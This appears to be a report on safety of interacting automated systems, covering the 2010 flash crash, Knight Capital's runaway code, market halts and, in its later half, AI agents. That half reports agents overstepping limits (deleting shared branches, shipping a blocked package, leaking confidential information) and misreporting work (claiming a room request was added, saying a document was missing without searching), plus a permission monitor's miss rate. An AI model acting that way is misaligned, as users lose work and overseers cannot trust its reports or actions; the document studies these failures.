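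*Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) still sees a role for platoons as an intermediate step. A person would drive the first truck and handle unexpected situations, while automated trucks followed and later learned to drive independently. This would improve the economics if the followers carried no drivers. But when a car cuts in or the radio fails, a truck with nobody on board must drive itself until it can rejoin the platoon or stop somewhere safe. Its developer needs much of the evidence required for a truck that drives alone to show that it can do this on a busy motorway.

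## Trading algorithms that react to one another

Trading programs react to prices and orders that other programs have just produced, often within thousandths of a second. They can amplify a fall in prices much as a line of cars on cruise control amplifies light braking. The harm is financial, but markets probably have the longest record of machines interacting faster than people can intervene. Exchanges also time-stamp every trade, which gives investigators better data than they get from most accidents.

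Competing firms keep their programs secret, so each has to base its response model on how the market behaved in the past. Firms commonly assume that somebody will buy if the price falls a little.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

An *E-mini* is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In 2010 each was worth about $50,000, and all of them traded on one electronic exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. The market was already nervous on the afternoon of 6 May, when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that the seller was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, although regulators did not name it.

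The staffs of the SEC, which regulates American shares, and the CFTC, which regulates American futures, reconstructed the crash in a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of their account.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts to sell. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms, which buy and resell within seconds, trade about 27,000 contracts with almost no net buying. |
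| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. Prices stabilise and then rise. |
| 3:08 p.m. | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price. |

The program was instructed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This is reasonable if high volume means that many people want to buy. But the high-frequency firms were largely passing contracts among themselves, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. The joint report found that the program responded by selling faster.

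A simple model shows how this feedback works. Suppose other trading amounts to $U$ contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands $n$ times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. The rate of selling $s$ then settles at

$$s = 0.09\,(U + ns), \qquad \text{or} \qquad s = \frac{0.09\,U}{1 - 0.09\,n}$$

If $U$ is 30,000 and each contract the program sells changes hands once, the program sells about 3,000 a minute. If each changes hands six times, it sells about 5,900 a minute. At 12 times or more there is no steady rate, and the program sells faster every minute until it has finished. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, an average of 2,600 a minute. This suggests that the feedback never ran out of control, but the average doesn't show how fast the program sold in the last minute.

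The pause came from a safeguard against chains of *stop orders*, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price down enough to trigger the next. If the exchange's software calculates that a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent, it stops all trades for five seconds. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, which gives programs plenty of time to react but people very little. An auction then sets the price at which trading resumes. According to the CFTC, the pause gives new orders time to restore the balance between buyers and sellers.

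The stock market had no uniform pause of this kind. Many firms' programs stopped trading automatically when prices moved too fast. This is a sensible fallback for one firm, but when many did it together, some shares had almost no buyers left. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value.

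### The dispute over causes

Kirilenko and colleagues had data identifying the account behind every E-mini trade. High-frequency traders handled 29% of the volume on 6 May but never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined. During the 13 minutes of falling prices, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The high-frequency traders could not have absorbed that difference, and their trading pattern did not change as prices fell.

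These firms may have done harm even though their trading pattern did not change. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that they had not caused the crash but had made it worse. In the three days before the crash, the firms made 34% of the purchases in which a buyer accepts the lowest price on offer. Their share was 58% just before a price rise and 15% just after one. They are very good at taking the last contracts at the old price before slower traders can. In a calm market this moves the price slightly sooner, but in a falling market it can add to the fall. The final version of the paper is more cautious about cause and effect. Even if its program did make the crash worse, a firm that compared the program's behaviour on 6 May with its behaviour on an ordinary day might have found nothing wrong.

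Nanex, a market data company, blames delayed price data and floods of quotes instead. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports Nanex's finding that the big seller's program never forced a sale at a lower price and sold most of its contracts after prices had hit bottom. The joint report's figures support Nanex on the timing, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold when trading paused. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study which found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available.

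Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* also objects that firms make many similar trades every year without trouble, but this one produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year.

In 2015, US authorities also accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, of *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Sarao admitted using a program that kept large sell orders just far enough above the market price to avoid being filled. On 6 May 2010, these orders made up 20 to 29% of all E-mini sell orders, and he admitted contributing to the imbalance. But he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., five minutes before the pause. UC Santa Cruz (2016) reports that a study by two University of California professors and a Stanford colleague found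 he was most likely not responsible for the crash.

The most convincing explanation is still that a large sale met a market with few buyers and fast trading amplified the effect. No trading program malfunctioned in any of these accounts.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because one of its own programs did malfunction. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years:

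1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, customers' orders activated Power Peg on that server. Without its counter, it kept buying and selling shares for orders that were already complete.

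Knight Capital made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%. The Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted the company.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Once trading began, engineers searched for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

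Unlike the supervisor of a platooning truck, Knight's staff had time to act. What they lacked was a rule for when to disconnect.

An automatic limit could have stopped the program much faster, within a second or so. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion that it did not own, an average of about $2.5 million per second.

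In a review the year before, Knight's staff listed the existing controls and verified that they worked. They did not validate that these controls were sufficient, because they did not consider what would happen if the order-sending program itself failed.

### Price jumps that last about a second

Both events lasted long enough to make the news, but much shorter ones are common. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 of them in American share prices between 2006 and 2011. An event counted if the price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to notice that her king is in checkmate, so people can do little during such an event.

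Johnson and colleagues think the cause is crowding. In their model, each trader sees only the last $m$ price movements and chooses from $2^{m+1}$ possible strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so $m$ is small and many programs end up with the same strategy. With $N$ traders, the typical imbalance between buyers and sellers is then at least about

$$\sigma \approx \frac{N}{\sqrt{3 \times 2^{m+1}}}$$

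For 1,000 programs that look back three steps, this gives 144. If they decided independently, the figure would be about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 32. The model therefore predicts more sudden jumps at speeds where only machines can trade. The data fit this prediction fairly well, since the pattern of event sizes changes for events shorter than about a second.

Golub and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. American rules generally stop an exchange from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange, but they protect only the best price on each exchange. A trader who wants to trade quickly can use an *intermarket sweep order*, which takes those best prices and sends the rest of the order to a single exchange.

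Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares this way. Exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at $50.00, 400 at $49.80 and 500 at $49.50. Exchange B has buyers for 100 at $50.00 and 2,000 at $49.99. The trader sends 100 shares to B and 900 to A, where the price falls by 1% almost instantly, without any program having to react to another. The trader could have sold all 1,000 shares on B for at least $49.99 each.

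Golub and colleagues found 5,140 events in the four months that had the most. Sweep orders started 68% of them, and 28% could not be classified. Johnson and colleagues had argued that a faulty rule about falling prices could not be the cause, because upward jumps were just as common. Their argument does not rule out sweep orders, which can push prices in either direction.

More recent data also suggest a shortage of orders. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded stocks in each of 2014 and 2021. Most events came just after the main session opened or closed, when there are few orders to trade against. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen beforehand, and the largest jumps involved little trading. If programs were setting off one another's trades, we would expect heavy trading. Henrichs and colleagues had incomplete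 order data and did not rule out other causes, but a temporary shortage of orders now seems the better explanation for most of these events. The remedy would then be to change the market's rules, since tests of individual programs would not find the problem.

### Checks on one firm's programs

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted six months after the 2010 crash, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Their systems must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule already applied to Knight, which believed it was complying. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

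The European Union added detailed testing requirements in 2018. A firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market and show that it will not contribute to disorderly trading and still works under stress. The firm must also have real-time alerts and a *kill switch* that cancels all its outstanding orders at once. The switch does not undo completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had already bought.

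The hardest part to test is how other firms' programs will react. Engineers can replay the prices of a past crash, but recorded prices do not respond to the new program's orders. A simulated market responds, but only in ways its designers expect.

### Controls on the whole market

Price bands and halts apply to everyone, whatever the cause of a price movement. Shares in most large American companies may not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The whole stock market halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, the market closes for the day.

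The two kinds of control work against different failures:

| Control | Would it have helped in the 2010 crash? | Would it have helped Knight? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Probably not, as the programs worked as intended | Yes, if the test included the eighth server |
| Limit on a firm's orders | Only if it slowed selling as prices fell | Yes, within seconds |
| Kill switch | Only if someone saw a reason to use it | Yes, with a clear rule for its use |
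| Price band on each share | Yes, against the most extreme prices | Partly, in the stocks that moved most |
| Market-wide halt | Probably, at today's 7% threshold | No, because the index hardly moved |

None of them does much about the very short events. The events that Golub and colleagues studied had an average price change of 2.45%, well inside a 5% band. Narrower bands would catch more of them but also interrupt much ordinary trading.

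### Whether halts help

The five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010 is the best-known evidence in favour of halts. E-mini prices had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23, while many shares, which had no such pause, kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. CME Group (2010) credited its safeguard with the recovery and urged regulators to require something similar in every market. It was promoting its own product, and a single recovery cannot show what would have happened without the pause. The explanation is plausible, though, because the pause stopped forced sales while buyers could still place orders. Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses that end in an auction, so that traders must submit orders together instead of racing to trade ahead of one another.

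The main objection to trading halts is that they can cause the rush to sell that they are meant to prevent. Suppose a fund has to sell today, the market is down 6%, and trading halts at 7%. If the fund waits, it may be unable to sell, so it sells now and pushes the market closer to the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

In January 2016, China introduced rules that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rules that evening. Bad economic news may explain the first 5% on each day, but the speed of the last 2% suggests that traders were racing to sell before the market closed.

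The American thresholds, 7% and 13%, are further apart. In March 2020, the 7% halt triggered on four days, but the 13% halt never did. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading. However, that month's falls came from the pandemic, and people had hours to think about them, so the episode is weaker evidence of how halts would work in a crash that programs cause within minutes.

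A trading halt in one security can also disrupt the pricing of another. On 24 August 2015, there were nearly 1,300 trading pauses in American shares and funds, many of them in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other, which they cannot do while trading in either is paused.

### Programs that learn to trade

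In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI in trading could lead many firms to take similar positions and sell at the same time. If several firms rely on the same model, each can stay within its own limits while their combined sales exceed demand. To anticipate this, a regulator would have to know which firms share a model.

The committee's other concern was that a program might learn that it profits from market stress and then act to make stress more likely, without anyone intending it. Sarao's spoofing was illegal because of his intent, and intent is hard to establish when a program finds a similar strategy by itself. Price bands and kill switches work regardless of intent. But a firm that lets its program keep learning also has to repeat its tests, since last month's results may be for a strategy the program no longer uses.

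## AI agents that deal with people and with other agents

An *AI agent* is a language model that plans its own steps and carries them out with software tools. It can attempt almost any computer task that someone describes in words, whereas a trading program can only place, change and cancel orders. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists running code, calling outside services and messaging other agents among the actions that these tools allow.

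This freedom makes agents hard to specify. Two TCAS units coordinate by exchanging a choice between up and down. AI agents instead exchange sentences, which can be vague, incomplete or false, and safety assessors can't list all the possible messages in advance.

An agent's behaviour also changes when its developer switches to another model. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels and estimated how much each would pay for one more point of guest-review score. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the estimate was $107 for the largest model, $222 for the middle one and $500 for the smallest. A travel company that moves to a smaller model to save money may change what its customers buy, and its test results for the old model no longer apply.

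### How people supervise an agent

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. By default it asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can switch to automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent at any time. Anthropic measured how both habits change with experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
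| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and next stopping. The new users had completed fewer than 50 sessions in the first row and around 10 in the second. The figure of over 40% is for users with about 750 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption does not always mean that the user caught a mistake. Users supplied missing information or corrections in 32% of the interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

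Requiring users to approve each of an agent's steps does not necessarily make it safer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and that people who see many requests stop paying close attention, as drivers do when they supervise a car that rarely fails. The approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, since most requests are probably harmless. A better test would be to insert a few dangerous requests into a practice project and count how many of them users approve.

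Users who approve automatically also leave most of the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

Most actions by AI agents do little harm if they go wrong. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). If the same rate applied to coding sessions with ten actions per message, a user would set off an irreversible action about once every 12 messages. In the sample, 80% of the actions appeared to have some kind of safeguard. A Claude model classified the actions from partial information, so these figures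 are rough.

The agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps only if it asks at the right moments, and Anthropic did not establish whether it does.

### Deleted branches and permission limits

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which an agent did more than its user wanted. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted *branches* (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. In the version Anthropic adapted from its log, the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued the command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

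Such a command usually takes effect within seconds, so if the agent does not ask first, the user can do little except repair the damage. Anthropic does not report how many branches the agent deleted or whether anyone lost work, so the incident gives little idea of how serious such errors usually are. It does show that one can happen without any software fault, since the tools did what the agent told them to do and the agent had misinterpreted four words.

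Anthropic's remedy sorts actions by the damage they could do:

1. The agent may read and search files without asking.
2. It may edit files inside the project, because the user can review those changes later.
3. For most other actions, such as deleting something on a server, a second model decides whether the user has authorised the action.

The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to allow something dangerous.

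In a test, this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who approves every action by hand sees 1,000 requests for each dangerous one. The automatic check blocks about five actions per 1,000, four of them harmless, and lets through roughly one dangerous action in six. Anthropic considers this much better than no check but possibly worse than careful approval by hand. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the second model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, which is the same kind of mistake the agent made when it deleted the branches.

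### A market run by agents

Interaction between agents raises a different problem, because the users on both sides might not see the conversation. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of interaction in a simulated market. In the larger version, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses. Each customer wanted certain dishes from a restaurant or certain jobs from a contractor, along with features such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses and questioned their agents, which could reply with offers. It then chose an offer and paid.

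The researchers scored each purchase as

$$U = VF - P$$

where $P$ is the price and $V$ is the value to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the items cost $20 on average, a complete order at $18 scores 40 − 18 = 22. An order at the same price from a restaurant without the outdoor seating scores −18.

When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the list of results was longer. With 100 results instead of three, the total score fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

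Agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but the smallest advantage, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, was 4.5 times (60% against 13%).

These percentages do not measure harm, because a customer loses nothing by taking the first offer if all the offers are equally good. Customers are harmed when offers differ. For example, if prices are spread evenly between $10 and $20, the first offer costs $15 on average, while the cheapest of three costs $12.50. Businesses would also have a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food, much as trading firms compete on speed.

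A marketplace could remove the advantage by collecting offers for a few seconds and showing them together in random order. This should work with most models, but not all. Of the 28 that Kireyev tested, 23 responded to differences between the hotels, but five, all small or weak, chose the first hotel on the list 88 to 100% of the time.

Two papers from 2026 report related habits, though neither tests the order of arrival in the same way. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, the first offer in a simulated market influenced the other side's opening offers, even though those agents were free to ignore it. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* describes a selling agent that pursued one of three buyers because that buyer's opening bid, $10.50, was slightly higher than the others. That buyer could pay up to $25.40, but another could have paid $40.11. After training, the agent explored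 all three buyers' interest before settling on one, so developers can probably correct the habit.

### How teams of agents fail

Agents also work in teams, often as copies of one model with different roles, such as programmer and tester. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 *traces*, or complete records of a run, from seven such systems. Six experts studied about 150 of them and identified 14 types of failure, which fall into three categories:

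| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | An agent repeats steps or does not recognise that the task is finished. |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | An agent withholds information that another one needs. |
| Checking the result | 24% | A tester approves a program that does not work. |

In one trace, an agent that managed a phone had the required username format but did not pass it to the agent in charge. That agent did not request it, and its attempts to log in kept failing. In another, a team of agents wrote a chess program and confirmed that the code compiled, but none of them checked it against the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check against the overall goal to the same system, its success rate improved by 15.6% with the same underlying model, so better organisation can prevent some failures.

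The shares are approximate, because a language model labelled most of the traces. In a comparison, the model found 77% of the failures that human experts had marked.

The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Several of the same researchers, with colleagues at IBM, applied the categories to newer models in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026). They examined 310 traces of agents diagnosing faults in computer systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 types of failure with Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B. Faulty checking was the strongest predictor of failure. But each trace comes from one agent working with its tools, so the results provide little evidence about coordination between agents.

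*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how newer agents deal with one another. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent had its own files and its own client, and the clients' interests sometimes conflicted. The researchers found no case in which an agent, on its own initiative, checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents with a list of colleagues to consult often contacted none of them unless the task mentioned that a colleague held a missing document. Some of the agents that contacted no one reported that the document had not been provided.

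Even when an agent noticed a contradiction, it did not always act on it. One shopping agent saw a merchant's statement that an item would be back in stock in 18 days and a warehouse list that showed the item was available, but it still abandoned the purchase.

So poor communication and poor checking persist in newer models. Shekkizhar and colleagues established which failures occur but not how often, so the percentages from 2025 may not hold for these models. The original 14 categories are also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared them with problems that developers had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found that 63% of the problems fit none of them.

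### Why testing each agent separately is not enough

Suppose a company has three agents check every invoice and pays if at least two approve it. Each agent, tested alone, wrongly approves 10% of the false invoices. If their errors are independent, at least two of them approve a false invoice with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8%.

But agents tend to find the same cases hard. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) notes that shared features of a request, such as its difficulty, explain much of why different models do well or badly together. Imagine that one false invoice in ten is a skilful forgery that each agent approves 82% of the time, and that each approves only 2% of the others. The average is still 10%:

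$$0.1 \times 0.82 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.10$$

The results for the group are very different, even if the agents never influence one another:

| False invoices approved by | Independent errors | Shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A given agent | 10% | 10% |
| At least two of the three | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.5% |

When the same invoices are hard for all three agents, the second and third add almost no protection, and all three together approve a false invoice 55 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Separate tests cannot reveal this if they report only each agent's average. The company has to give all three agents the same invoices and count how often they are wrong together. An agent based on a different model may help, but only if different invoices are hard for it.

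Agents that talk to each other can also make errors that none of them would make alone. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of forecasting agents that criticised one another's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. In another arrangement, each agent passed its work to the next, and later agents accepted a confident estimate without checking whether evidence supported it. These are single cases, so they do not show how common the problem is. Checks on each component cannot replace checks on the whole system. This is true of the line of cars on cruise control, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents.

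### Testing agents before release

Simulated users are the cheapest way to test how an agent deals with people. In Microsoft's ThinkingBox test environment, a simulated user answers the agent's questions, and the software then checks what the agent changed. In one example, a travel agent program told a customer that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the booking's special requests field was still empty, an error that a tester who read only the conversation would have missed.

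Microsoft ran 12 models on 507 tasks, 20 times each. Repetition matters because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. Even 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% on that task, at 95% confidence.

A simulated user does not get tired of approving requests unless someone programs it to. Trials with real people are therefore necessary to measure attention, misunderstandings and how long people take to notice a mistake. These trials are slower than simulations and put real work at risk, so it makes sense to begin with tasks the user can easily undo.

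A test of how an AI agent deals with other agents has to include other agents. Bansal and colleagues argue for simulating the whole market, because parts that work well separately can produce bad results together. Such a test covers only the kinds of agents included in it, so if they all run on the developer's own model, it will not reveal much about dealing with a competitor's agent that lies about its prices.

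Testers can also cause failures deliberately, which is called *fault injection*. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) contrasts this with studies that wait for failures to occur. A tester could have one agent falsely report that a hotel is full, then count how many other agents check the report before they book somewhere more expensive. Testers should also delay, repeat and drop messages, as they should when testing a platoon of trucks.

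The test also needs a separate score for each agent. In one negotiation run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, two agents agreed on a payment of $24,000 for a service failure and passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure, and scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct. The supplier would not have learned this from a single score for the outcome.

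### Limiting the damage

Logs help investigators find out what went wrong if they record the finished work and every change the agents made to files or databases, as well as the messages. Otherwise, when an agent falsely reports that a document is missing, an investigator cannot tell whether it lied, searched in the wrong place or never searched. Logs do not stop an action in progress, but automatic checks can use the same records. Sebin and colleagues recommend that an agent not be able to declare a repair finished until another system confirms it, for instance by checking that the original alarm has cleared.

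Permission limits work even if the agent misunderstands its task. An agent that can read a database but not write to it cannot delete a customer's record. The software has to enforce the limit, because an agent can ignore a message from another agent. In one of the tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a security agent marked a malicious software package as blocked, and the release agent shipped the code anyway. A release system that refused any blocked package would have prevented this.

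Making a fast agent's actions reversible gives people more time to intervene. A server could keep deleted branches for 30 days, and a shop could hold an agent's order for an hour before charging for it. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reliably undone. If such actions are as rare as Anthropic's 0.8% figure suggests, a developer can require human approval for all of them without asking so often that people stop reading the requests.

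### Protocols, identity and certification

Companies have published several standards for how agents communicate. Bansal and colleagues list the main ones as of October 2025:

| Protocol | Origin | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | Connects an agent to tools |
| Agent2Agent | Google | Carries messages between agents |
| Agent Communication Protocol | IBM | Carries messages between agents |
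| Agent Network Protocol | Chang and colleagues, with support from a W3C community group | Secure communication without a central operator |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google, with more than 60 organisations | Lets agents make payments |

W3C is the standards body for the web, but support from one of its community groups does not make a protocol a W3C standard.

The payments protocol uses digitally signed "mandates" to record what a customer has authorised. A shop can then check that an agent is acting for that customer, and both sides have evidence if they later disagree. But a signature proves only who authorised a purchase, not that the agent understood what the customer wanted. Similarly, a signed message from a truck with a faulty sensor can still be wrong.

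The message formats do not solve the coordination problems either. Cemri and colleagues saw agents misunderstand each other within a single system, even though they had no trouble exchanging messages. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that replacing the protocol with a simple relay made no systematic difference to the results. They suggest that messages should have separate fields for what an agent can do, where its information comes from and what it may disclose. The receiving software could then refuse a claim without a source, or check the claim automatically.

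Certification is better developed for organisations than for the agents they build. Auditors can certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, but they assess how the organisation manages AI, not how a particular agent behaves. A useful certificate for an agent would have to list the agent's model version, tools and permissions, and the kinds of people and other agents it may deal with. The certificate would also have to lapse when any of these changed. If a developer replaced the model every few months, the agent would have to be retested each time.
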